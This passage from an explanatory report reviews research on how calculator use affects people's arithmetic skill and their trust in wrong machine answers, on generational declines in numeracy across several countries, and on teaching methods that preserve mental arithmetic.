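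Catching one error did not make students generally wary. Those who had doubted an answer went on using the calculator about as often. In Study 2, they were not significantly more likely to doubt the answers to −9 × −7 and 0.5 × 0.9 than students who had not been suspicious earlier. LaCour and colleagues reported a link between earlier and later suspicion in Study 3, but the statistical model behind that estimate seems to have failed. It gives an enormous difference between the two problems, with a standard error of zero, even though almost the same share of students was suspicious on each.

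### When people trust the calculator over themselves

About forty years earlier, in 1980, Robert Reys and colleagues tested students and adults who were already good at estimating. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) reports that the participants estimated an answer and then checked it on a calculator the researchers had rigged to give wrong answers. They usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was at fault. Craghead does not say how many did so.

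LaCour's students might have missed an error because they had no idea what the answer should be. The people in Reys's study had already made an estimate, so they could see that the calculator disagreed with it. They had the skill they needed but trusted the calculator over their own estimate, which is automation bias rather than lost skill. Everyone in the study estimated well, so it cannot show whether good estimators are better than poor ones at rejecting a calculator's wrong answers.

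Glasgow and Reys also gave college students a rigged calculator in *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students* (1998). LaCour and colleagues cite it as an earlier use of the method to see how far highly numerate people defer to calculators.

A survey of strong mathematics students gives some idea of why people defer to calculators. In *What to Trust*, McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013) asked 111 pupils taking advanced calculus at four American high schools to imagine solving a problem by hand, checking it on a graphing calculator and getting a different answer. Sixty said they would trust the calculator, 39 their own work, and 12 neither.

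Pupils who trusted the calculator and pupils who trusted themselves most often gave the same reason, the risk of a careless mistake. The first group thought they had probably slipped up on paper, while the second thought they had probably pressed the wrong key. About four in ten said they would check their work before deciding. The question was hypothetical, so the answers show how pupils think about a conflict between the calculator's answer and their own, but they might act differently in a real one.

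The pupils' choices were not significantly related to their teachers' ratings of their mathematical ability. Their confidence did not match their ability very well either. Five pupils said they would trust the calculator because they doubted their own mathematics, but their teachers rated three of them among the strongest in the class. Six others trusted their own work because they were confident in it, and none of them was in the top group.

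This can be consistent with LaCour's finding that numeracy helps, because the two studies deal with different steps. A student who sees 60 must first notice that something is wrong, which requires some knowledge of what the answer should be. The student must then decide whether to blame the calculator, which depends on how much the student trusts it. McCulloch and colleagues took the disagreement as given and asked only about the decision. Numeracy may mainly help people notice a conflict, so more mathematics lessons might not do much for people who notice the problem and still defer to the calculator.

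Deferring to a calculator is usually sensible. Suppose a person gets 5% of sums wrong by hand, and 1% of the calculator's answers are wrong because of a mistyped key. In 10,000 sums, the person alone will be wrong about 495 times, and the calculator alone about 95 times. When the two disagree, the calculator is right in about five cases out of six. These figures are invented, but most people have probably found that the calculator is usually right when they disagree with it.

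The same reasoning shows when to stop deferring to the calculator. A rough estimate can easily be out by 15%, so someone who expects about 50 and sees 60 has little reason to blame the calculator. But a careful estimate of the same subtraction is very unlikely to be out by more than half, so an answer of 114 should make that person doubt the machine. A sensible person using rough estimates could therefore have accepted the Study 1 errors, so the larger errors in Studies 2 and 3 are better evidence of uncritical use.

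Retyping the sum is normally a good check too, because it catches mistyped keys. If an ordinary calculator gives the same answer twice, the answer is very probably right for the sum the person typed. A student who retyped 1,994 − 1,942 and accepted the second 60 had followed a sound procedure, but the calculator had a fault that real calculators almost never have. Asking an AI system to repeat its answer may be a poorer check, since whatever caused a mistake can cause it again.

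### Whether calculators caused the failure

LaCour told Times Higher Education that today's students have had "less practice calculating simple problems by hand" than earlier generations. He also suggested that people mistake what technology lets them do for an ability of their own. Both are plausible reasons for missing a calculator's errors, but the experiment tested neither. Nearly all the students had presumably grown up with calculators, and the researchers did not compare heavy calculator users with the others. LaCour and colleagues acknowledge that calculators are now so common that a controlled experiment on their long-term effect would be prohibitively difficult or impossible.

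Students were also poor at estimating in the early 1980s, when few of the elementary teachers in Suydam's survey allowed calculators in lessons. Craghead cites American national assessments, reported in 1984, in which only 21% of thirteen-year-olds picked the right estimate for 3.04 × 5.3 from a list. LaCour and colleagues cite a 1982 teaching experiment with sixth-graders as evidence that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it. This doesn't rule out calculators as a cause, because pupils could still use them at home. But schools may never have taught most people to estimate well.

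The results of LaCour's studies could reflect trust in the calculator, weak arithmetic or inattention, because every wrong answer came from the calculator. A different comparison group, shown the same wrong answers (60 and 648) in a classmate's handwriting, would have helped to separate trust from the other two explanations. If that group had caught many more errors, it would have suggested that the students with calculators were deferring to them. If it had missed just as many, weak arithmetic or inattention would have been more likely.

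The link between numeracy and noticing wrong answers has a similar limitation, because the researchers measured students' existing numeracy and did not teach anyone more mathematics. Students who do well on a numeracy test may also be more patient or careful, which could explain part of the link. Still, the link held across three groups of students, and it agrees with common sense, since spotting a wrong answer requires some idea of the right one.

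It also leaves open how much production skill a good checker needs. The numeracy test covered both understanding and calculation, so a high score could reflect either. LaCour and colleagues had a rough measure of fluency, based on how quickly students answered eight of the questions. They tested whether it predicted who would use the calculator and found a significant result only in Study 3. They did not test whether it predicted who would notice errors.

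These results all come from one research team. A 2019 conference poster by LaCour, Martis and Davis, *Undergraduates’ Uncritical Calculator Usage Is Mitigated By Concrete Problem Presentation*, reaches the same conclusions from three studies with 360 participants. In the published paper, almost exactly the same number of students were shown wrong answers, so the poster probably describes the same data. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment.

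LaCour and colleagues suggest learning more about the cause by giving the rigged calculator to adults of different ages and asking how much they normally use a calculator. Older adults who learned arithmetic before calculators were common might notice more of the errors. But age would be an imperfect stand-in for calculator use, because schools changed in many other ways over the same decades.

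## Arithmetic across generations

Most calculator trials lasted weeks or months, so they could not show what happens when each generation does less arithmetic by hand than the one before. Researchers have studied this by giving the same or similar tests to people who went to school at different times. In Canada, Northern Ireland and the Netherlands, young people became slower or less accurate at arithmetic during the 1990s and early 2000s, although Dutch pupils got better at estimating. Calculators may have contributed to the losses, but schools were also changing how they taught mathematics. In one long-running American study, number skill began to fall among people who left school before pocket calculators went on sale.

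### University students in Canada and Northern Ireland

Jo-Anne LeFevre, a psychologist at Carleton University in Ottawa, spent about 20 years giving students timed sums such as 25 + 73 + 16. University Affairs' *Big drop in math skills of entering students* reports that students in 1990 solved an average of 80 problems in the time allowed, but fifteen years later students solved only 60. Carleton University's *Math Fluency Practice* similarly reports that students educated in the 1990s scored 20% lower than those educated in the 1980s.

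*Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* (LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie, 2017) extends the comparison to 2010, when students were about half as fluent as those of the early 1990s. Fluency combines speed and accuracy. The article also puts the decline at 25% to 40% over 20 years, so its exact size is uncertain. The students were all aged 18 to 24 and the analysis allowed for differences such as gender, but the article gives no sample sizes.

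Some of the decline in fluency was a loss of speed. Students remembered the answers to simple divisions such as 48 ÷ 6 only about 40% of the time. Otherwise they subtracted the divisor repeatedly, built on a fact they knew (6 × 6 is 36, and two more sixes make 48) or guessed. They understood division but were slow at it. They were also unsure of the procedures for multiplying or subtracting longer numbers.

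Students who have plenty of time can still do much of this arithmetic. Boyle and Farreras (2015), in *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, gave 200 American undergraduates ten questions from a 1932 school test, with no time limit. Of the 97 who worked without a calculator, 75 correctly multiplied 92 by 34. All 103 with a calculator got it right. But the calculator did not help students decide what to do. One question asked how much money a boy had at first if he bought six oranges at five cents each and had 15 cents left. Seven students with calculators got it wrong, compared with five without. The study has no scores from 1932 for comparison, so it does not show how much skill students had lost.

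The drop in Northern Ireland covered more than calculation. Mulhern and Wylie (2004), in *Changing levels of numeracy and other core mathematical skills among psychology undergraduates*, compared students who started psychology degrees in 1992 and 2002. The later students did worse in all six areas tested: calculation, algebra, graphs, proportion, probability and estimation. The average score fell from 53% to 41%, according to LeFevre and colleagues. LaCour and colleagues took 20 of their 28 numeracy questions from Mulhern and Wylie, so the decline was in the kind of knowledge that helped students notice a calculator's wrong answers.

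The overall decline did not continue. Psychology students in Northern Ireland averaged 46% on the same test in 2013, a little better than in 2002. However, scores on a set of calculation questions first used in 1984 fell markedly over the three decades.

### Dutch pupils and long division

The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where national assessments tested representative samples of pupils at the end of primary school, aged about twelve. Hickendorff, Heiser and colleagues (2009), in *Solution strategies and achievement in Dutch complex arithmetic*, report that scores on written multiplication and division fell by more than one standard deviation between 1987 and 2004. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in 2004 would have ranked in the bottom sixth in 1987. An expert panel had set a standard for at least 70% of pupils to reach. In multiplication and division, half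 of pupils reached it in 1997 and 12% did in 2004.

To find out why, Hickendorff and colleagues looked at how 1,618 pupils had worked out their divisions, 574 in 1997 and 1,044 in 2004. Four problems appeared in both years. The share of correct answers fell from 71% to 52% on one similar to 736 ÷ 32, and by 15 to 21 percentage points on the other three.

| How pupils answered the four shared problems | 1997 | 2004 |
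|---|---|---|
| Traditional long division | 37% | 14% |
| Subtracting multiples of the divisor, or splitting up the numbers | 22% | 22% |
| An answer with no written working | 26% | 45% |
| Other methods, unclear work or no answer | 14% | 19% |

*Shares of all answers in Hickendorff and colleagues. Columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

Dutch schools had been replacing long division with a method in which pupils subtract convenient multiples of the divisor. To divide 432 by 12, a pupil might take away 20 twelves, then 10, then 6, and add these up to get 36. This method worked about as well as long division in both 1997 and 2004, but its use did not grow. Instead, more pupils wrote down only an answer, which was much less accurate, even though the instructions were clearer in 2004 that they could write their calculations in the booklet.

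By 2004, about half the boys usually wrote down no working, compared with a quarter of the girls. These pupils may have worked out the answers in their heads, estimated or guessed. Pupils who were weak at mathematics left out their working more often than strong ones, although they had more to gain from writing it down.

The switch to unwritten answers explains only part of the decline, because pupils also became less accurate with each method. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a right answer by long division in 2004 were about 41% of the 1997 odds, so a pupil with a 70% chance of success in 1997 would have had about a 49% chance in 2004. The fall for subtracting multiples was smaller, from 70% to about 58%. Different pupils chose different methods, so these figures do not show how much a given pupil would gain by switching.

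### What happened to each skill

Pupils in the Dutch assessments improved at some skills other than written arithmetic. Between 1987 and 2004, they got much better at estimation and general number concepts, and somewhat better at percentages and at mental addition and subtraction.

| Skill | What happened | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Written arithmetic with longer numbers | Fell | Netherlands, 1987 to 2004; Canada, about 1990 to 2010 |
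| Recall of number facts | Probably fell, but the evidence is indirect | North America, since the 1930s |
| Estimation | Rose among Dutch pupils; fell among Northern Irish psychology students | 1987 to 2004; 1992 to 2002 |
| Number concepts | Rose | Netherlands, 1987 to 2004 |
| Applying mathematics to problems | Fell | Canada, since 2003 |
| Noticing an unexpected wrong answer | Not measured | |

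The evidence on number facts is indirect because it comes from different kinds of study. *Are East Asian Versus American Differences in Arithmetical Ability a Recent Phenomenon?* (Geary, Salthouse and colleagues, 1996) cites descriptions of American children in the 1930s, who typically knew the basic facts by the end of third grade. It also cites studies from around 1990 in which only about half of North American college students seemed to know all the basic addition and subtraction facts. Without these facts, both quick estimates and exact calculation are harder.

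For estimation, the Dutch result deserves more weight than the Northern Irish one. It comes from national samples of children, whereas the Northern Irish result comes from psychology students, and the mix of people who study psychology can change a great deal in ten years. The Dutch result also shows that pupils can get worse at written arithmetic while getting better at estimating. That is encouraging for anyone who has to check a machine's arithmetic, but the pupils were told to estimate, so the result doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted when a calculator gave a wrong answer.

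Canadian pupils' ability to apply mathematics seems to have declined later than the basic fluency of students entering university. Around 2010, Canada still ranked fifth of 30 countries on the PISA mathematics test, which asks 15-year-olds to use mathematics in realistic problems. Two researchers told University Affairs that these scores were unrelated to university entrants' fluency. But the scores were already starting to slip. C.D. Howe Institute's *Getting Math Instruction Right* reports that every province had lost more than 20 points since 2003, roughly a year of learning, and that the decline began well before the pandemic. Tramonte and Emery (2026) estimate that the median student's drop by 2025 ranged from 2.1 years of learning in Quebec to 4.8 in New Brunswick. Calculators were common long before 2003, so they are unlikely to have triggered this later decline.

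### University entry, curriculum and practice

When more people go to university, students' average arithmetic score can fall even if nobody's arithmetic has changed. This could explain much of the 12-point fall among psychology students in Northern Ireland. Mulhern and Wylie mention widening access to university, and they found that students with higher mathematics qualifications scored better. In 2013, medical students averaged 73% on the test, 27 points more than psychology students, so even a modest change in who studied psychology could have lowered the average substantially. Changes in university entry may also have affected the Canadian results, but they cannot explain the Dutch ones, which come from primary schools.

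The main alternative explanation to calculators is a change in what schools taught. Dutch schools adopted "realistic" mathematics, which builds on children's own methods and sets problems in everyday situations. The new textbooks left out traditional long division. Pupils then got worse at written division and better at estimation and number concepts, much as we would expect if schools had moved lesson time from the first to the other two. Calculators could also have reduced pupils' practice at division, but they less readily explain why estimation improved.

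The timing fits less well. More than 90% of Dutch schools already used the new textbooks in 1997, when over a third of answers still relied on long division. Teachers may have been slow to give it up, since 41% said they still taught it in 2004. Hickendorff and colleagues did not study calculators, so they could not test whether greater calculator use went with less written work.

In Canada, LeFevre and colleagues point to provincial curriculum changes in the late 1990s that spread lessons over more topics. Ontario's curriculum came to list 50 to 75 specific expectations for each grade, and elementary teachers the researchers interviewed blamed low fluency on a lack of practice time. But most students who were 18 to 24 in 2005 had learned their multiplication tables before the late 1990s, so the changes came too late to explain most of the decline up to 2005. They may have affected later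 students.

An earlier reform fits the dates better. Many of the observers in University Affairs blame the movement led by the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics from about 1989, which emphasized concepts more and memorization less. Boyle and Farreras note that the council also recommended calculators at every grade for lessons, homework and tests. Pupils whose schools followed this advice got less drill and used calculators more at the same time, so comparing them with earlier pupils cannot show which change mattered.

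The most direct evidence against calculators is a correlation LeFevre and colleagues found between the decline in fluency and when students said they had first used a calculator. Early calculator use could have prevented children from becoming fluent, but students who started younger had probably also gone to school more recently, under a different curriculum. Some parents and teachers may also have given calculators to children who were already struggling. And the students were recalling their first use many years later.

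### Americans and Chinese of two generations

Comparing countries can help show whether modern life inevitably weakens people's arithmetic. In the mid-1990s, Geary and colleagues tested 190 adults in the United States and China. The younger groups were university students, and the older groups were mostly in their sixties and seventies.

| Number correct in the time allowed | Younger Americans | Older Americans | Younger Chinese | Older Chinese |
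|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 37 | 46 | 47 | 33 |
| Judging whether given sums were right | 67 | 57 | 99 | 58 |
| Comparing strings of digits | 54 | 41 | 55 | 38 |

*Average scores in the 1996 study, rounded.*

Young people usually do better than old people on timed tests, and both younger groups were much faster at comparing digits. The younger group was also better at adding in China, but in the United States the older adults were ahead. Of all the measures in these generational studies, the one in the second row comes closest to measuring checking skill. Younger Americans did better on it than older Americans, but far worse than their Chinese peers. Being faster at adding evidently did not make the older Americans faster at judging other people's sums. However, the test instructions included a prompt to look for errors, which an ordinary calculator display lacks.

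A second study, *Computational and reasoning abilities in arithmetic* (Geary, Hamson and colleagues, 1997), tested 372 American and Chinese sixth-graders, twelfth-graders and older adults and took account of differences in IQ. The older adults in the two countries differed significantly on only one of five arithmetic tests, on which the Americans did better. Among the pupils, the Chinese did better on all five, including two tests of reasoning through word problems. Geary and colleagues concluded that arithmetic had declined across generations in the United States and improved in China, most likely because of schooling. Wider university entry cannot explain the American decline, because the American pupils were among the stronger mathematics students in their schools.

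Everyone in these studies took the tests at about the same time, and *Age and cognitive skills* warns that comparing age groups in this way mixes the effects of ageing with those of belonging to a different generation. Comparing two countries helps, because ageing should affect Americans and Chinese in similar ways. The comparison shows that arithmetic skills in the two countries diverged, but it is less informative about how much of the gap came from American decline and how much from Chinese improvement.

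HealthDay's *Go Figure* describes a study in which people who went to school in China did mental arithmetic faster than people who went to school in Canada, though both groups got the answers right. Calculators could also have produced this gap, since Chinese elementary and middle schools rarely used them. But Chinese and North American schools differ in many other ways, including how they teach number facts.

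### Decline before the pocket calculator

The Seattle Longitudinal Study is more useful for separating the effect of calculators from other causes because it goes back further. Researchers tested adults every seven years from 1956 to 1998, adding new participants each time, so they could compare people born in different years at the same age. *An Historical Framework for Cohort Differences in Intelligence* (Schaie, Willis and Pennak, 2005) describes the results for 13 groups, with birth years centred on 1889 for the earliest and 1973 for the latest.

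Number skill rose among the earliest groups, peaked in the group born around 1924, and then fell with each later group. The next three groups were born between 1928 and 1948, so nearly all of their members had left school by the late 1960s. Pocket calculators reached homes in the 1970s, so they cannot have caused the decline in these three groups by harming their schooling.

This does not completely rule out calculators even for these groups. Schaie and colleagues compared people at the same age, so they tested each later group seven years after the one before. Many of those tests took place after calculators had become common, and some adults may have lost skill because they no longer did sums by hand, which would be deskilling rather than never-skilling. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates mix differences between generations with the effects of when people were tested.

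Other explanations for the early decline do not work well either. Reasoning scores rose by about half a standard deviation between the groups born around 1931 and 1952, so people were not becoming less able in general. The average school year grew from 170 days for the 1924 group to 180 for the 1952 group, so they were not getting less schooling. It is also unlikely that later volunteers simply came from weaker families, because Geary and colleagues report the same decline within families, with grandparents outperforming their children at arithmetic and those children outperforming their own.

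A change in what schools asked pupils to practise fits better. Progressive educators had argued since the early twentieth century for less rote recitation, and textbooks gradually introduced other kinds of mathematics in earlier grades. Schaie and colleagues describe an exercise in cutting out a triangle and folding it into a solid, which appeared in a college textbook in 1894, a seventh-grade one by 1955 and a third-grade one by 1971. Pupils could not spend the time these exercises took on sums. But the Seattle researchers did not measure how much arithmetic each generation had practised, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

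### How much of the decline is due to calculators

This evidence does not show what percentage of the decline calculators caused. In the United States they are unlikely to account for all of it, because the decline seems to have started before schoolchildren had them. In the Netherlands, changes in teaching explain the mixture of losses and gains better than calculators do, and in Northern Ireland a change in who went to university may explain much of the decline. Of these results, only the Canadian correlation links lower fluency to calculator use itself, and it cannot separate the effect of early calculator use from the effects of other changes.

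Calculators alone also probably don't explain a loss as large as the Dutch one, because the average class in the classroom trials lost almost no skill in written arithmetic. But calculators could have done harm indirectly if schools decided that written methods were no longer worth much lesson time once pupils had calculators. Pupils would then have practised less even when they weren't using a calculator, and the loss would look like the result of a curriculum change. The trials could not detect this effect because both groups usually followed the same curriculum. The generational studies would include it, but they cannot separate it from the effects of reforms that schools would have made anyway.

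## Conditions under which calculator users kept their skills

The effect of calculators on skill depended on whether teachers used them to replace practice or to add to it. People learning new arithmetic facts remembered more if they tried to produce each answer before seeing it. Pupils who already knew some of their multiplication facts lost nothing by practising with a calculator. Two long projects, in England and Australia, suggest that teaching mental arithmetic alongside calculators also protects skill, although neither assigned children at random. Tests without calculators probably help too, but little direct evidence supports this.

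### Learning the skill before using the tool

The oldest advice is to teach arithmetic before introducing calculators. In *Who is being sensible about calculators?*, Foxman and Duffin report Suydam's 1979 conclusion that calculators did not harm pupils' calculation if the pupils had already learned the basics. They point out that this conclusion concerned paper-and-pencil methods, not mental arithmetic.

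Bringing in the calculator too early may mean pupils get less practice, as perhaps happened in Grade 4. It also makes answers harder to check. If a finger slips and the display shows 63 for 7 × 8, a pupil who has never learned that the answer is 56 has nothing to compare it with.

People disagree about which basics children must learn before they use calculators. Green, in *Calculating the difference*, cites a 1978 list by Bell and colleagues with only three: single-digit arithmetic, a good understanding of place value, and the ability to estimate and check. England's National Numeracy Strategy later advised against using calculators for calculations until a child could add and subtract any two two-digit numbers mentally. England's 2013 curriculum, quoted in Boorman's *Should primary school children be 'calculator aware' or 'calculator beware'?* (2015), was stricter. It said to introduce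 calculators only near the end of primary school, and only if written and mental arithmetic were secure. A pupil could meet the 1978 standard without knowing long division, but probably not the 2013 one. Researchers do not seem to have tested these thresholds against each other.

*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14 and gives schools the fullest recent guidance. Its section on calculators relies mainly on the meta-analyses by Hembree and Dessart and by Ellington. Hodgen and colleagues conclude that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic. They advise against daily use in primary school but favour more frequent, unrestricted access in secondary school.

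The case for treating younger children differently rests partly on the loss in Grade 4, which Hodgen and colleagues put at −0.15, based on seven results. It also draws on an analysis of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, from 2007. Among pupils aged nine and ten, scores were lower in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. Among pupils aged 13 and 14, scores were higher in countries with unrestricted use than in countries with a ban.

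Comparisons between countries are weak evidence, because countries differ in much more than their rules on calculators. Foxman and Duffin describe a 1991 comparison in which Switzerland and Korea scored well and kept calculators out of lessons until late in secondary school. But France and the former Soviet Union, which did not ban calculators, also scored well. The results for older pupils are especially hard to interpret. In the 1995 round of TIMSS, 13- and 14-year-olds in Hong Kong and Singapore used calculators a lot and did very well, but their schools only introduced calculators in that year. Their scores may owe more to their earlier schooling without calculators than to calculator use.

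Hodgen and colleagues also cite a five-year English study in which pupils tended to do worse if they had access to calculators either on most days or rarely. This does not show that moderate use is best, because teachers who rarely allow calculators may differ from other teachers in many ways.

*Calculators as a case study for GenAI adoption in education* draws similar advice from a 2025 review of arithmetic fluency by McNeil and colleagues. It recommends that elementary school pupils become fluent before using calculators, because earlier use improves performance at the time but weakens long-term retention.

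Teaching the skill first remedies never-skilling, but it may not prevent deskilling. Pupils who learned arithmetic before getting a calculator usually went on doing some by hand at school, so continued practice may explain why they kept the skill. An accountant who learned long division thirty years ago and has not practised it since may have lost it.

### Trying before looking

Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz tested whether it matters how pupils get answers while practising. According to Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), third-graders, aged about eight or nine, spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers themselves and then checked them on a calculator, while the others read the answers off a calculator from the start. Everyone then took a test that included multiplication problems they had not practised.

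Pupils who knew few multiplication facts did better on the test if they had worked out the answers themselves than if they had used a calculator. For pupils who already knew some, the method made no difference. This is direct evidence for teaching the skill first and for having pupils try a problem before looking at the answer. But the experiment covered a single class period, which is too short to show what would happen over a school year.

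Producing an answer has an advantage over reading it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In *Why Do The Math?*, Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008) studied it under tighter control with 32 undergraduates, using problems such as A + 4 = E, where the student counts four letters on from A. Students could work these out but had never practised them, so nobody started with an advantage.

Each student practised six problems without a calculator and another six with one, 36 times each. The calculator was a laptop that gave the answer after two key presses, and students had to use it even if they thought they remembered the answer. The full correct answer appeared on the screen for a second and a half after every attempt, with or without the calculator, so students saw each fact equally often. The main difference was how they got the answer. They took a test without the calculator straight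 after each kind of practice.

| | Practice without the calculator | Practice with the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers students felt they knew by heart, end of practice | 71% | 64% |
| Practised answers students reported recalling in the test | 70% | 48% |
| Correct answers in the test, practised and new problems together | 90.5% | 86.4% |

*Results in Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs.*

Response times support the students' reports. Counting four letters takes longer than counting two, but after practising without the calculator, students answered both kinds of problem at about the same speed, which suggests they were remembering the answers. After they practised with the calculator, the longer counts still took more time. Students were also no more accurate on problems they had practised with the calculator than on problems they had never seen.

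The benefit did not extend to new problems, unlike in the experiment with third-graders. Children learning multiplication still have methods to learn, but Pyke and colleagues suggest that undergraduates may already count through the alphabet as well as they ever will, so they have little to improve except their memory of particular answers.

The students also overestimated what they had learned from the calculator. By the end of practice they felt they knew 64% of the answers, but they recalled only 48% in the test. Without the calculator, they judged their knowledge almost exactly right. Seeing a familiar answer on a screen can apparently feel like remembering it. People who regularly read answers off a machine may therefore misjudge how well they could do without it.

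A later experiment suggests that trying to remember an answer matters more than working it out. Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2018), in *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*, let people answer new arithmetic problems from memory whenever they could. Otherwise, depending on the condition, people worked out the answer, used an ordinary calculator, or used a calculator with scrambled keys. People remembered the most answers after using the scrambled calculator.

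This is probably because people try their memory first when the alternative is a nuisance, and each attempt strengthens the memory. The researchers also found that once people had started a calculation, in their heads or on the calculator, they rarely stopped because they had remembered the answer. They therefore recommend trying to recall the answer before starting. The finding may help explain why LaCour's four-second delay did not make students more suspicious, since the delay began after they had entered the problem. Exaly's *Aryn A Pyke publications by year* also lists a 2011 paper by Pyke and LeFevre titled *Calculator use need not undermine direct-access ability*, where "direct access" means recalling an answer without working it out.

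Generating answers also matters when there is no calculator. In *Comparison of opportunities to respond and generation effect*, Burns and Varma taught seven multiplication facts to 103 fourth- and fifth-graders using four versions of a rehearsal exercise. The number of facts pupils retained depended on how often they had to respond and how far they had to generate the answers themselves.

Pupils who try first will sometimes get the answer wrong and may remember the mistake. McNamara (1995), in *Effects of prior knowledge on the generation advantage*, also compared children who worked out products with children who read them off a calculator. Boorman quotes McNamara's warning that wrong answers "exist at some strength and compete with the correct answer". This risk is a good reason to correct each attempt promptly. The third-graders checked their answers on a calculator, and the undergraduates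 saw the right answer after every problem. These experiments therefore support trying first and then checking, but not trying without feedback.

### The same lesson taught two ways

Suppose a pupil who does not yet know 7 × 8 has a calculator and a sheet of multiplication problems. In an "answer first" lesson, the teacher lets the class key in each problem and copy down the result. The pupil enters 7 × 8 and writes 56 without trying to recall the answer. Later, she means to enter 38 × 7 but accidentally presses the 8 twice, so the calculator multiplies 388 by 7 and shows 2,716. She writes that down too, because she had no answer in mind to compare it with.

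In an "attempt first" lesson, the teacher asks pupils to write an answer or a rough estimate before they touch the calculator. A pupil might not remember 7 × 8 but know that 7 × 7 is 49. She adds another 7, makes a slip and writes 57. The calculator shows 56, so she can see that her method was right and her addition was out by one. If 7 × 8 comes up again, she has a recent attempt and its correction to remember. For 38 × 7 she writes 280, because 40 × 7 is 280. When she accidentally presses 8 twice and gets 2,716, she sees that the answer is about ten times too big, enters the problem again and gets 266.

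With the same problems and the same calculator, a lesson takes longer when pupils attempt each problem first than when they read the answers off the calculator. In Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's experiment, the pupils who read the answers got through more problems and made fewer errors during practice, but the weaker pupils learned less this way. A teacher who judged the lesson by completed worksheets would therefore choose the less effective method for those pupils.

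The benefit also depends on the pupil. One who already knows her tables gains little from writing 56 before the calculator shows it. She may still gain from estimating 38 × 7, because the estimate can help her catch keying errors.

### Teaching mental arithmetic alongside the calculator

The Calculator-Aware Number project gave children calculators before they had mastered arithmetic. It involved 15 primary schools in England and Wales and, according to Boorman, ran from 1986 to 1992, including a continuation phase. Foxman and Duffin report that children had calculators to explore from the age of six and did not learn the standard written methods.

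Their teachers taught them mental methods instead. One was to break up the numbers, so that 38 × 7 becomes 30 × 7 plus 8 × 7, or 210 + 56. Tes' *Encouraging calculators* reports that the project's activities required children to calculate mentally rather than rely on the calculator. Teachers also expected pupils to decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using.

Kenneth Ruthven later compared older primary pupils who had been through such a curriculum with pupils from other schools. Hodgen and colleagues report that the project pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent in it, and used calculators less often and mental methods more often. Free access to a calculator evidently need not make children dependent on it. The other schools gave pupils daily "quickfire" mental arithmetic, which taught them to answer quickly or give up, and most of the explicit teaching of calculation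 there dealt with written methods.

The results were weaker among younger children. Green reports that project pupils up to age seven performed about the same as others on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. The open-ended lessons may have suited some children and left others behind. Cambridge Mathematics reported that the project had no clear long-term effect on results overall, so it seems to have done more to change how pupils calculated than to raise their scores.

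Australia's Calculators in Primary Mathematics project, led by Susie Groves and Kaye Stacey, was similar but measured children's progress more systematically. It began around 1990 and involved more than 1,000 children who started in kindergarten or Year 1. The comparison group consisted of third- and fourth-graders at the same schools who had been too old to take part. Boorman reports that the children who were used to calculators did better at mental computation, and Groves and Stacey found no evidence that the children had come to rely on them.

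Comparing children at the same schools rules out some differences between neighbourhoods, but the groups reached the same grade in different years. The project also gave teachers new ideas and support. Boorman adds that teachers in the Australian project liked calculators but rarely used them. If so, better teaching of number may explain more of the gain than the calculators.

The English project has the same difficulty because it changed the curriculum, the teaching and the tool together. Foxman and Duffin note that schools in such projects agree to take part and receive guidance that ordinary schools do not. Duffin was also the project's evaluator. Hodgen and colleagues quote the project's leaders warning against adding calculators to a conventional curriculum without careful planning. Schools that only hand out calculators should not expect the same results.

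Foxman and Duffin concluded that there were two "proven routes" to fluency with numbers: teaching mental arithmetic before allowing calculators, and teaching it alongside them. "Proven" is too strong for projects without random assignment. But both routes involve a lot of mental arithmetic, so this practice may matter more than the age at which children first use a calculator.

Mental arithmetic is also useful for checking a calculator's answer. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* recommends that pupils work out a rough answer before they use a calculator.

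Green describes other checks that Girling proposed in 1977. A pupil can ask whether the answer makes sense, repeat the calculation by a different method, or look at a pattern such as the last digit. Checking the last digit takes little arithmetic, but pupils have to learn to do it.

The English and Australian results concern children's mental calculation, not whether they noticed wrong answers on a calculator. Pupils who can estimate can compare the display with their estimate, but they may still accept a wrong answer, as the good estimators in Reys's experiment usually did. Pupils may therefore need practice at rejecting wrong answers as well as at estimating.

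### Tests without the calculator

An important test without calculators gives pupils a reason to keep practising arithmetic by hand and teachers a reason to leave time for it. Taking the test is also practice, because pupils have to recall facts without help. And a poor score can correct the overconfidence that Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs found among people who had practised with a calculator.

England's national tests for 11-year-olds once included a paper that allowed calculators. In December 2012 the government announced that it would ban calculators from the tests, and a minister said that children were using them "too much, too soon". Angier's *From soundbite to sound practice* quotes a 2011 warning by the schools minister Nick Gibb that children who used calculators too young could become dependent on them.

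England's National Foundation for Educational Research found some evidence against that fear in a trial described in its *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up*. It gave the same test to one sample of pupils with calculators and to another without. The pupils without calculators scored slightly higher on average and did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions.

These pupils had clearly kept enough skill for that test. Part of the reason may be that the national tests allowed calculators in only some papers. But NFER's results cannot show what protected the pupils' skills, because it compared pupils with and without calculators on the day, not pupils who had grown up under different testing rules.

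Important tests affect what teachers do. Boorman reports that Ruthven found significant changes in teaching at the Calculator-Aware Number schools after national tests began. Boorman also predicts that the ban would reduce calculator use in lessons. It is harder to tell whether the ban improved arithmetic, because England introduced a new curriculum at about the same time.

Students can also learn with a tool and then do well on a test that doesn't allow it. Boorman describes a Florida study in which 17 teachers were trained to use graphing calculators. Their 360 students made significant gains on the state test compared with 209 students of other teachers, even though the test allowed only basic calculators. But the study tested the value of training teachers, and all the students took the same test.

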